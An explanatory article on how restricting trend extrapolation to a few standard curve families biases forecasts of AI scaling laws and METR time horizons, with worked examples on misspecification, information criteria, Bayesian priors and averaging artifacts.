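# Bias from restricting candidate models to a few standard curve families

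## Curve families and how forecasters choose among them

In trend extrapolation, an analyst fits a formula to past measurements and uses it to predict later values. Most analysts try only a few formulas, typically a straight line, an exponential, a power law and an S-curve, and keep the one that fits the data best. If the true relation is not among these, they still choose one, and their forecast follows its shape. The resulting error matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers use fitted curves to plan expensive training runs, and because much of the public argument about the pace of AI rests on one fitted trend.

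Choosing a curve is difficult when several fit the data. Suppose an analyst measures a quantity once a year for six years, with an error of about 5% on each reading, and three quite different curves pass within 5% of every point.

| Year | Measured | Exponential | S-curve (logistic) | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
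| 3 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 7 | | 26.4 | 24.3 | 33.3 |
| 9 | | 34.8 | 28.3 | 100 |
| 20 | | 160 | 38.6 | no value |

The exponential doubles every five years, the S-curve levels off at 40, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 10. With errors of that size, a forecaster cannot tell from six readings which curve is right, yet by year 9 the highest forecast is more than three times the lowest.

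Forecasters have split in a similar way over real data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, fits an exponential to the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped model to the same data and projects a plateau in the near future, while METR's exponential keeps accelerating.

### The terms of fitting

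A curve family is a formula with free parameters, which are numbers estimated from the data. The exponentials y = a·e^(bx) form one family, where a sets the starting level and b sets the growth rate. Fitting an exponential means choosing the a and b that bring the curve closest to the data points. The candidate set is the group of families that an analyst fits and compares.

Forecasters usually define the closest curve as the one with the smallest fitting error, which combines the residuals (the gaps between each measured value and the curve) into one total. Least squares, the most common rule for combining them, squares each residual before adding. The Huber loss also squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a single outlier has less influence on the curve.

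R-squared turns the fitting error into a score. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals around the curve to the sum of the points' squared distances from their average. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the curve does no better than a flat line at the average. Almost any curve that rises when the data rise scores high, even if its shape is wrong. In the example above, the exponential scores 0.999 and the best straight line still scores 0.986, even though the yearly gains nearly double over the period, which no straight line can match.

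Extrapolation is prediction outside the range of scales or dates used for fitting, and a high R-squared inside that range is weak evidence that the prediction will be accurate. Small errors in the data also have larger effects farther from that range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows this for a power law fitted to evenly spaced scales. An error in a point at the middle of the range only shifts the fitted line slightly up or down, while an error at either end tilts it, so the resulting prediction error grows with distance. Forecasters can account for this with an uncertainty band that widens with distance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) includes such a band, but its calculation assumes both the power law and its floor, so the band reflects uncertainty about the slope but not about the choice of curve family.

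The more direct check is to keep some observations, called held-out data, out of the fit and see whether the curve predicts them. For forecasting, these should lie beyond the fitted range, since points held out from the middle test only interpolation. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does this throughout its results, with separate symbols in each plot for the fitted points and the points that test extrapolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a formula by its predictions at the scale where someone will make a decision, and looking at the residuals as well as the fitted exponent.

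### The standard families

Seven families cover most of what forecasters of AI fit.

| Family | Formula | Behaviour in the long run | Plot that makes it straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bx | Gains the same amount at every step, without limit | y against x |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(bx) | Grows by the same percentage at every step, without limit | log y against x |
| Power law without a floor | y = A/x^α | Falls by the same percentage with every doubling of x, towards zero | log y against log x |
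| Power law with a floor | y = E + A/x^α | Falls towards E and never goes below it | log (y − E) against log x |
| Logistic | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(x − m))) | Starts out nearly exponential, passes K/2 at x = m, levels off at K | log (y/(K − y)) against x |
| Hyperbolic | y = a/(T − x) | Reaches infinity at x = T | 1/y against x |
| Piecewise linear | y = a + bx up to x = c, then slope d | Keeps its last slope for ever | Two straight segments |

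Exponentials and power laws are easy to confuse. An exponential multiplies y by a fixed factor each time x increases by a fixed amount, while a power law does so each time x is multiplied by a fixed factor. Lowering y along a falling power law therefore takes large increases in x. With α = 0.3, for example, halving the part of y above the floor takes about ten times as much x.

Unlike an exponential's, a hyperbola's percentage growth rate rises over time, as 1/(T − x), and becomes infinite at the finite date T. Forecasters use the family as a simple picture of growth that feeds on itself, without expecting any measured quantity to literally grow this way.

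Forecasters mostly use the piecewise line on a logarithmic axis, where each segment is an exponential with its own doubling time. One reason to consider it is that the doubling time of METR's (2026) task-length measure was 196 days over the whole series since 2019 but 89 days for models since 2024. These figures predate a March 2026 correction. A forecast from such a curve depends entirely on the last segment, which often has the fewest points.

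Among the curved families, only the exponential and the power law become straight on ordinary logarithmic axes without further information. Taking logarithms turns y = a·e^(bx) into log y = log a + bx, and y = A/x^α into log y = log A − α·log x. Both are equations of a line, so an analyst can fit them by linear regression, which has an exact solution and requires no search. The slope is also easy to interpret. For an exponential, the doubling time is 0.693/b. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reads METR's chart this way. A straight line on its logarithmic axis means exponential growth, and a new model above the line suggests faster growth than that. He also points out that METR's interval for that model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. A log axis makes this interval look modest because it draws 5 to 66 hours at the same width as 5 to 66 minutes.

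A power law with a floor E, y = E + A/x^α, is curved on log-log axes. Its slope at any point is −α·(y − E)/y, so the apparent exponent is the true exponent α times the share of y that lies above the floor. Where the floor makes up half of y, the apparent exponent is half the true one. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out can easily understate exponents by a factor of more than two in practice. An analyst who knew E could subtract it to recover a straight line, but E usually has to be estimated as part of the fit.

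### Training loss and time horizons

Two kinds of data supply most of the evidence on curve choice in AI. One is training loss. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually follows. Lower is better. Developers train a ladder of small models, record the loss of each, fit a curve, and extend it to a model they have not yet built. A formula of this sort is a scaling law, and the most common one is

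L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The curve's own five parameters are E, A, B, α and β. E is the loss floor, also called irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) credits the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022. Both the formula and the standard recipe for fitting it are called Chinchilla. The recipe applies the Huber loss to the logarithms of the losses, runs a local search from each of 4,500 starting points, and keeps the best result.

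The formula has two inputs, parameters N and tokens D, but many charts plot loss against compute alone, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND. If a developer always uses 20 tokens per parameter, then C = 120N², and N grows as the square root of C. Substituting gives a floor plus two power laws in C, with exponents α/2 and β/2. These combine into one power law only if α equals β, so someone who fits the simpler curve L = E + A/C^γ to such data is usually using a slightly different family from the true one.

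The other kind of data is METR's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the length t of each task. For some tasks they had to rely on estimates. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and for every agent the researchers fitted

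probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so the fitted h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and is unrelated to the β in the loss formula. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works on a task. In a separate step, Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of h on the models' release dates. They therefore chose two curves, a logistic curve across tasks and an exponential trend across release dates.

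A laboratory that doubts its loss curve can pay for another training run at a scale it chooses, but new time horizons come only with new AI models. Each horizon is also imprecise. METR's January 2026 table, for example, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Why the lists stay short

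The most defensible reason for keeping to a few standard curve families is that data are scarce. Kwa and colleagues had data on 12 frontier models and used a two-parameter exponential because they judged that a formula with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. Loss data sets are only somewhat larger. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe analysts fitting five parameters to data sets that often have a few dozen points.

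Forecasters also choose curves partly for convenience. Linear regression on logarithms takes one line of code, whereas fitting a formula with an unknown floor or ceiling requires a numerical search that can stop at a poor answer. Habit matters too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* places METR's chart in a line of exponential charts that goes back to Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a chip kept doubling, which held for more than 50 years. Such success makes an exponential the natural first guess for the next technology. In work on training loss, the natural first guess is a power law, and even the alternatives to the Chinchilla formula that Mlodozeniec and Frei list are other combinations of power laws.

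Comparing only a few curve families can make the best-fitting one look better established than it is. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares its power laws with only one alternative, an exponential decay towards a floor. For loss against data, the power law's mean squared error is 50 to 100 times smaller in every case. This is strong evidence against the exponential but much weaker evidence for the power law, because the comparison did not include a curve with a bend.

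### Four errors that look alike

A forecast from a fitted curve can go wrong in several ways that produce the same symptom, a miss, but call for different remedies.

A curve family is misspecified when none of its members is the true relation. Misspecification bias is the resulting error that remains however much data of the same kind the analyst collects. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), for example, a single power law with a floor was too low for the smallest training runs and too high for the largest. More runs at the same scales would make the fit more precise without removing these errors.

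Choosing a different curve cannot correct biased sampling in the data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can score them, and so leave out much of the messiness of real work. Even a curve that fit these scores perfectly would describe tasks that are unrepresentative of real work.

Overfitting, which is close to the opposite of misspecification, occurs when the family is so flexible that the fit follows the noise in the sample and predictions on new data get worse. A polynomial of degree five has six parameters and passes exactly through all six points of the opening example, so its R-squared is 1. Extended to year 9, it gives a value just below zero. More data of the same kind would reduce the overfitting.

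Selection-induced bias is the overstatement of the chosen model's score that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. Suppose ten formulas predict equally well and an analyst ranks them on three held-out points. One formula will rank first by luck, and its score on those points will be better than it can achieve on new ones.

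## What a fit returns when the true curve is not on the list

In real data, it is hard to tell how much of a forecast's error comes from noise and how much from fitting the wrong curve family. The example below has no noise, so all of its forecast error comes from the choice of family.

### A power law fitted to a loss with a floor

Suppose the true loss at scale x is L = 1 + x^(−0.5), a power law with a floor of 1. An analyst measures the loss exactly at x = 1, 10 and 100, but fits a power law without a floor, L = A/x^α, by linear regression on log-log axes.

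The three losses are 2, 1.316 and 1.1, with base-10 logarithms 0.301, 0.119 and 0.041. For three evenly spaced points, the regression slope is half the difference between the last value and the first, here (0.041 − 0.301)/2 = −0.130. The line passes through the average of the three logarithms, 0.154, at the middle point, so log L = 0.284 − 0.130·log x, or L = 1.92/x^0.130.

| x | True loss | Fitted power law | Error |
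|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.922 | −4% |
| 10 | 1.316 | 1.425 | +8% |
| 100 | 1.100 | 1.057 | −4% |
| 1,000 | 1.032 | 0.784 | −24% |
| 10,000 | 1.010 | 0.581 | −42% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.001 | 0.320 | −68% |

R-squared on the log axis is about 0.95 (1 − 0.0018/0.0355). But the fitted curve drops below the floor at x ≈ 153, just past the last measurement, and at x = 1,000,000 it gives less than a third of the true loss.

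The same three points are enough to determine the three parameters of a power law with a floor exactly: E = 1, A = 1 and α = 0.5. The analyst missed this answer only because that family was not in the candidate set.

### The member that the fit converges on

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked out what happens in general when the model is wrong. He studied maximum likelihood, the rule that picks the parameters θ under which the observed data would have been most probable. Berk and Huber had already asked, independently, whether such estimates still converge on anything when no θ is true. Under fairly general conditions they do, and the limit is the member of the family with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth:

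D(g‖f_θ) = E_g[log g(Y) − log f_θ(Y)].

Here g is the true distribution of an observation Y, f_θ is the distribution under the model, and E_g is the average over data drawn from g. The divergence measures how much more probable the data are under g than under f_θ, on average and on a log scale. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

*MLE under model misspecification* (Stanford lecture notes, 2016) gives a short argument for the result. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood per observation approaches E_g[log f_θ(Y)], which equals E_g[log g(Y)] − D(g‖f_θ). The first term does not depend on θ, so the θ that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the divergence.

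For curve fitting the formula becomes more concrete. If the errors are normal with a constant spread σ, the divergence between the true curve m(x) and a fitted curve c_θ(x) is the average of

(m(x) − c_θ(x))² / (2σ²)

over the sampled values of x. The nearest member is thus the curve with the smallest average squared gap from the truth, which is also what least squares finds. Scales outside the sample carry no weight in this average. A curve can be the nearest member between x = 1 and x = 100 and still be far from the truth at x = 1,000,000, as the power law was.

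Statisticians call the parameters of the nearest member of the fitted family pseudo-true. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues that they are the actual target of the fit under misspecification, though they may not answer the analyst's question.

### What more data changes

More measurements bring the fit closer to the nearest curve in the family and shrink the error bars around it. The next table gives the standard 95% interval for the fitted line at x = 1,000,000, where the true value is 1.001. Each fit uses a power law with no floor and noise-free runs spaced evenly in log x between 1 and 100.

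| Number of runs | Fitted exponent | R-squared | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.004 to 27 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.31 to 0.33 |

The interval contains the truth only with three runs, when it is too wide to be useful. The forecast itself hardly changes. The standard formula treats the gaps between the points and the line as random noise that averages out, but here the gaps come entirely from the curve's bend, which averaging does not remove. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) describes the same mistake in linear regression generally, where an analyst who ignores misspecification treats nonlinearity as if it were noise.

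White's sandwich estimator fixes part of this problem by computing standard errors from how the residuals vary with x, without assuming that the model is right. These errors can differ greatly from the usual ones. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six characteristics of the tracts. For the industrial share of building use, the sandwich error was 1.84 times the usual one, so an effect that had seemed clear, at 2.8 standard errors from zero, was only 1.5 from zero. But the sandwich interval still describes the nearest member, so a forecaster gets a more accurate margin of error around the wrong curve. *The Statistical Compass* notes that the interval does not show whether that member is the one the analyst wanted.

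Measuring over a different range changes the forecast because it changes which member of the curve family is closest to the true curve. Fitting three noise-free runs at each of three ranges gives quite different power laws for the same true curve.

| Scales sampled | Fitted exponent | R-squared | Forecast at x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 0.130 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50, 70.7, 100 | 0.053 | 0.998 | 0.67 |
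| 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The fit to the narrowest range has by far the highest R-squared, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. The fit with the lowest R-squared gives the best forecast, and its data lie closest to the target.

For straight lines, Buja and colleagues prove that the best-fitting slope depends on where the x values fall if and only if the true relation is not a line. Two teams that sample different x values can therefore report different exponents for the same system without either making an error. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the idea to other kinds of regression and defines a family as misspecified for a given relation if its best-fitting parameters change with the sampled x values.

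According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, loss follows a power law in the amount of training data only over a middle range, between a plateau at small amounts, where the model does little better than guess, and a floor at large amounts. A fit that includes points from either end will return an exponent that mixes the power-law range with the flat part of the curve.

### Three parts of a forecast error

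A forecaster with several families can also pick the wrong one, so the total error has three parts. Let a family's limit be the forecast it would give if the analyst repeated the same measurements without end and the noise averaged out. Let the best family be the one on the list whose limit lies nearest the truth at the scale of interest. Then

forecast − truth = (forecast − limit of the chosen family) + (limit of the chosen family − limit of the best family) + (limit of the best family − truth).

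The first bracket is estimation noise, the second is the error from choosing the wrong family, and the third is the error that remains because the true curve is not on the list.

Suppose the list holds a power law without a floor and a straight line in log x, L = a − b·log x. Fitted to runs at x = 1, 10 and 100 without measurement error, they forecast losses of 0.32 and −0.78 at x = 1,000,000. (The line's formula allows negative values, although loss cannot be negative.) An analyst chooses the line, and a small measurement error changes the loss at x = 100 from 1.10 to 1.08, which lowers the forecast to −0.83. Of the total error of −1.84, −0.06 comes from noise, −1.10 from choosing the line over the power law, and −0.68 from having no family with a floor on the list.

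More runs at the same scales would remove the −0.06. They would remove the −1.10 only if the curve that fits best in the sampled range also forecasts best, which is likely here. The −0.68 would stay until the analyst added another curve family or sampled other scales.

### Why AIC, BIC and Bayes factors only rank the list

Analysts often choose between families with a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria,

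AIC = 2k − 2ℓ and BIC = k·ln n − 2ℓ,

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and ℓ is the highest log-likelihood the family reaches. Lower is better. A Bayes factor compares two families by the probability each gives to the data, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand.

All three scores are relative. Hansen (2019), in *Model Selection*, writes the divergence of a model from the truth as a constant that depends only on the truth, minus the model's expected log-likelihood. An analyst can estimate the second term from data. Computing the constant would require knowing the true distribution, but the constant is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from another. The difference shows which family is nearer to the truth, but not whether that family is close to it.

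In the 1,000 noise-free runs, the power law without a floor has an R-squared of 0.96 on the log axis, compared with 0.58 for the exponential without a floor. Both families have the same number of parameters, so AIC and BIC favour the power law by the same margin, more than 2,000 points. As a rough Bayes factor, that margin means odds of more than 10^400 to 1 in favour of the power law, even though its forecast is wrong by 68%.

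AIC is also of limited use for forecasting because it estimates how well a fitted curve would predict new data of the same kind, which here means new runs between x = 1 and x = 100. Even a perfect estimate of that accuracy would be weak evidence of how well the curve predicts at x = 1,000,000.

Bernardo and Smith's *Bayesian Theory* (1994) calls a problem M-closed if the list of candidates contains the true model and M-open if it does not. In an M-closed problem, BIC and Bayes factors will normally find the true family given enough data. In an M-open problem, the same calculation leads to the nearest family, with scores that look just as decisive. A test that can reject the whole list has to compare each curve with the data, not only with the other curves.

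### A truth with zero prior probability

Bayesian inference has the same problem, even though it spreads belief over many curves and updates it as data arrive. The updated probability of a curve is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that curve. Leaving a curve off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so its updated probability is also zero, whatever the data are.

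Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that after n observations, the probability of a parameter value θ is roughly its prior times e^(−n(d(θ) − d*)), where d(θ) is its divergence from the truth per observation and d* is the smallest divergence available. Every value except the one closest to the truth therefore loses probability exponentially fast. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the same result for a finite list, where all the probability ends up on the closest entry even if every entry is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi add that if two entries are equally close, the probability can swing back and forth between them forever.

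A tiny prior and a zero prior can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. In the worked example, if an analyst gave the power law with a floor a one-in-a-million chance, the 1,000 runs would shift practically all the probability to it. With a prior of zero, the same runs would leave the analyst almost certain that the floorless curve was correct.

Gelman and Shalizi do not think that reserving some probability for "none of the above" is a small technical repair. To update that probability, an analyst needs the probability of the data under a hypothesis that nobody has specified, and the number chosen can change the results substantially. A very flexible model may also exclude the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that even models with infinitely many parameters concentrate on the nearest available distributions when the truth lies at a distance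 from all of them.

Gelman and Shalizi's solution is to check where the model fails. In a study of American voting, Gelman and colleagues first assumed that income had the same effect on the vote in every state. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so they turned to a model that was not on their original list, in which the effect varied by state. With it, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that any of their models was true.

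### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have debated the same problem in discussing inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. Van Fraassen (1989) objected in *Laws and Symmetry* that scientists can compare only the hypotheses somebody has thought of, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". Believing a hypothesis means at least thinking it more likely true than false, so believing the winner requires a prior reason to think that the truth is probably on the list. An analyst who thinks there is a 40% chance that the true curve is among the candidates cannot consistently give the winner a probability above 40%.

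Philosophers disagree about who has to supply that reason. Psillos challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth more probably lies outside the list. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, reply in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the burden falls on whoever draws the inference. They argue that the inference is not rationally compelling without some reason to think that scientists tend to find the right hypothesis. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* finds that the best-known attempts to defend the rule unchanged do nothing to weaken the objection, and recommends changing the rule.

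In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) argues that a scientist may infer the best explanation only after forming justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. This seems right for curve fitting too, though it concedes much of van Fraassen's point. By Davey's standard, an analyst who has tried four standard formulas because the software offered them is still at an early stage. One who has searched widely, or who has a theory of why loss should approach a floor, is in a better position because of that search or theory, not because of how well the winning curve scored.

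Forecasters have an easier task than the one van Fraassen set, because they need only a curve that is close enough to the true one at the scale they care about. A weaker form of the objection still applies, since they need some reason to think the list contains such a curve.

### When a wrong family forecasts well

People usually defend short lists with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. That remark is too general to answer the worked example, because it would excuse any curve. The statistician David Cox, whom Buja and colleagues quote, thought it unhelpful "just to say that all models are wrong", since simplification is part of what a model is. Gelman and Shalizi say the harm from a wrong model can range from none to profound. The harm depends on which part of the model is wrong and how far away the forecast is.

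A wrong assumption about the noise often does no harm to the fitted curve. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, established exactly when an analyst can assume the wrong noise distribution and still recover the true parameters of the average relation. Golden (2019) gives the example of linear regression, where the estimates converge on the true values if the formula for the average is right, even if the rest of the model is wrong. The error bars may still need correcting. An analyst who assumes normal errors when the real ones are skewed is therefore protected, but one who leaves out a floor is not, because the formula for the average is then wrong.

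A wrong formula for the curve can also do well near the data. In the worked example, the power law without a floor is never more than about 8% off between x = 1 and x = 100, and it is 10% too low at x = 200. That may be accurate enough to fill a gap between measurements or to plan a run twice as large as the last. *Models as Approximations II* gives grounds for feeling "less guilty" about simple models when they capture the essential features of the data.

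Farther out, the forecast is accurate only while the missing feature stays small relative to the loss. Suppose the true floor were 0.001 instead of 1. The same fit to runs at 1, 10 and 100 would then predict a loss of 0.0102 at x = 10,000, a hundred times the largest measured scale. The true loss there is 0.0110, so the error is 7%. At x = 1,000,000 the fit would predict 0.0010, half the true 0.0020. The analyst would have no warning, because the fitted curve passes within 0.2% of all three points, and a measurement error of 1% would hide the floor.

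## Why different curves can fit the same data

Measurement error can hide a curve's floor or ceiling. For example, an S-curve that has not yet begun to level off is almost identical to an exponential, so an analyst with only early data cannot tell which is right.

### An S-curve before it bends

A logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and midpoint t₀ has the formula K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). Let u = e^(r(t − t₀)), which is close to zero long before the midpoint and equals 1 at the midpoint. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by u gives

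logistic = K·u/(1 + u).

The logistic curve K·u/(1 + u) is the exponential K·u divided by 1 + u. It falls short of that exponential by the fraction u/(1 + u), which is also the share of the ceiling K reached so far.

| Logistic, as % of ceiling | Exponential, as % of ceiling | Shortfall of the logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5% |
| 10 | 11.1 | 10% |
| 25 | 33.3 | 25% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% |
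| 90 | 900 | 90% |

Few measures of AI capability are precise enough to show a 10% shortfall. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice that estimate.

A fitted exponential comes closer still, because its starting level and growth rate can be adjusted to match the data. Suppose an analyst takes noise-free readings at even intervals while the logistic climbs from 0.1% to 10% of its ceiling. Over that hundredfold rise, the exponential that fits best on a log axis stays within about 4% of the logistic. By the time the logistic reaches 90% of its ceiling, the same exponential is nearly nine times as high.

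Taking more readings over the same range helps little. The two curves typically differ by 1.3%, so if each reading had 10% noise, the analyst would need about 240 readings to detect the bend at two standard errors. Extending the readings to the midpoint would reduce the number needed to five.

Early data barely constrain the ceiling of a fitted logistic. Well before the midpoint, a logistic with ceiling K, midpoint t₀ and growth rate r is approximately K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt), so K and t₀ affect the curve only through the product K·e^(−r·t₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that product unchanged. The fit will still return a ceiling, but its value depends mostly on noise. An exponential and an S-curve can therefore both pass close to METR's time horizons but give different forecasts of whether a plateau is near.

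### Averages that imitate another family

An average can have a shape that none of its components has. Suppose a quantity is the average of many components, each decaying exponentially as e^(−μt), and that their rates μ follow a gamma distribution. This is a flexible distribution for positive numbers, with density proportional to μ^(a−1)·e^(−bμ). The average at time t is then

[b^a/Γ(a)] · ∫ μ^(a−1)·e^(−bμ)·e^(−μt) dμ,

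where the integral runs over all positive rates and b^a/Γ(a) is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b + t)μ). What remains is the integral for a gamma distribution with b + t in place of b, which equals Γ(a)/(b + t)^a. The average is therefore

b^a/(b + t)^a = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

This is a power law in b + t, and it looks straight on log-log axes once t is much larger than b. The average decays more slowly over time because the fast-decaying components disappear first and leave the slow ones. With a = b = 1, the average's rate of decay drops from 1 at the start to 0.1 at t = 9, although each component's rate stays constant.

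Murre and Chessa, in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, apply this result to students whose chance of an error falls exponentially with study time. They point out that only a gamma distribution of learning rates gives exactly this power law, and that the average stays exponential only if all students learn at the same rate. But several other distributions come close. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is (1 − e^(−t))/t, which is within 1% of 1/t from t = 5 onwards. Rates that follow a bell curve cut in half at zero also lead to a 1/t decline. An analyst cannot infer from the shape of such a decline which distribution of rates produced it.

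The forecast still depends on the mixture, especially its slowest components. At t = 20, rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 give an average of 0.050, and rates spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 give 0.041. At t = 1,000, the first average is 0.001 and the second is more than 20,000 times smaller, because even the second mixture's slowest components have almost vanished.

An average of relatively few exponential curves can look like a power law. Murre and Chessa simulated students with noise-free exponential learning curves over 20 learning episodes, averaged the curves, and fitted both an exponential and a power law to the average. With more than a few students, the power law had the higher R-squared.

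### The dispute over practice curves

Psychologists have argued for decades over which curve describes how people get faster at a task with practice. The standard answer was long a power law. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged it in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), using 40 data sets from 475 people in 24 experiments. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, they found that an exponential fit more than 80% of the individual cases better, and that averaging over people created a bias towards the power law.

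That paper reports a similar pattern in its own experiment on the sense of balance. When the curves were fitted to each person separately, the power law's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's. When they were fitted to all 921 data points together, the difference was negligible, because pooling had removed the information that distinguished the two families.

One reply is that a single person's curve may also be an average. Murre and Chessa note that a student learning foreign words finds some easier than others, so the student's overall score can follow a power law even if each word has an exponential curve. This explains why some individuals show power laws, but it does not make the power law more fundamental, because it still comes from averaging, over words instead of people.

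The list of formulas also affected the result. According to Anderson (1999), Heathcote and Mewhort had earlier objected that most power-law fits left out the intercept, the response time that would remain after unlimited practice. They thought exponentials might fit better once it was included. Leaving the floor out of a scaling law is the same omission, and it can change which family fits best.

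The three researchers who wrote the 2000 paper later helped to revise its conclusion. In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues still regard the power law as an artifact of averaging. But they object that the power law and the exponential, the two curves the debate had mainly been about, both assume that improvement slows steadily from the start, which is sometimes clearly false. Using a method that accounts for differences in the formulas' flexibility, they found that a delayed exponential described the data better than either curve in a clear majority of experimental paradigms.

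A high fit score can leave it unclear which curve best describes forgetting. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* compares a power law with a sum of two exponentials on Hermann Ebbinghaus's data from 1880 and on data from three later learners. Every fit has an R-squared of at least 0.97. The power law has the better AIC for Ebbinghaus, by 7.5 points, while the two exponentials have the better AIC for one of the later learners, Dros, by 7.9. Averaged over all four learners, the AICs are close, at −22 and −23.5. A researcher with data from only one of these learners could therefore have confidently chosen either curve, depending on the learner.

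Averaging can produce S-curves as well as power laws. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, consider memories whose strengths follow a bell curve and all fade at the same constant rate. A person can recall a memory only while its strength is above a threshold. The share recalled falls slowly while few memories are near the threshold, quickly when the peak of the bell curve crosses it, and slowly again at the end. This produces an S-curve even though each memory's strength declines in a straight line. AI benchmark scores usually measure the share of tasks a system passes, so an S-curve in a score may similarly reflect the spread of task difficulty, even if the underlying capability is improving steadily.

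### Different forecasts from one formula

Even within one family, different parameter values can fit the data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. They demonstrate it with ten artificial measurements of loss, with 2% noise, at training compute between 10^17 and 10^21 arithmetic operations. They fit a power law with a floor, L = E + A/C^α, to these points twice, starting the search for parameter values from a different place each time.

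The fitting errors of the two fits differ by less than 0.12%, and both are within 1% of the lowest possible error. But at 3 × 10^23 operations, 300 times the largest measured scale, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 74.6. The difference in loss is much smaller, with forecasts at that scale ranging from 0.120 to 0.239 across all fits within 1% of the lowest possible error. Where a curve is nearly flat, a modest difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute.

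A tolerance of 1% is also strict. With ten points and normal errors, a curve whose squared error is 1% above the minimum makes the data only about 5% less probable than the best-fitting curve does. A conventional 95% confidence interval would include curves with squared errors up to roughly 50% above the minimum, and therefore an even wider range of forecasts.

Mlodozeniec and Frei then examined four real sets of 81 to 149 training runs each. Two came from the Chinchilla and Llama 3 papers, one from a study by Apple, and one from an open project called Delphi. They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula by the standard recipe, using 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other parameter settings that fitted at least as well but gave the highest or lowest forecast at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these extremes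 by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

These factors measure something slightly different from the 74.6. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so part of the spread comes from incomplete optimization. But the search for extreme forecasts was local and may have missed more extreme ones. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but not always. On the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points produced a better fit than 3,125.

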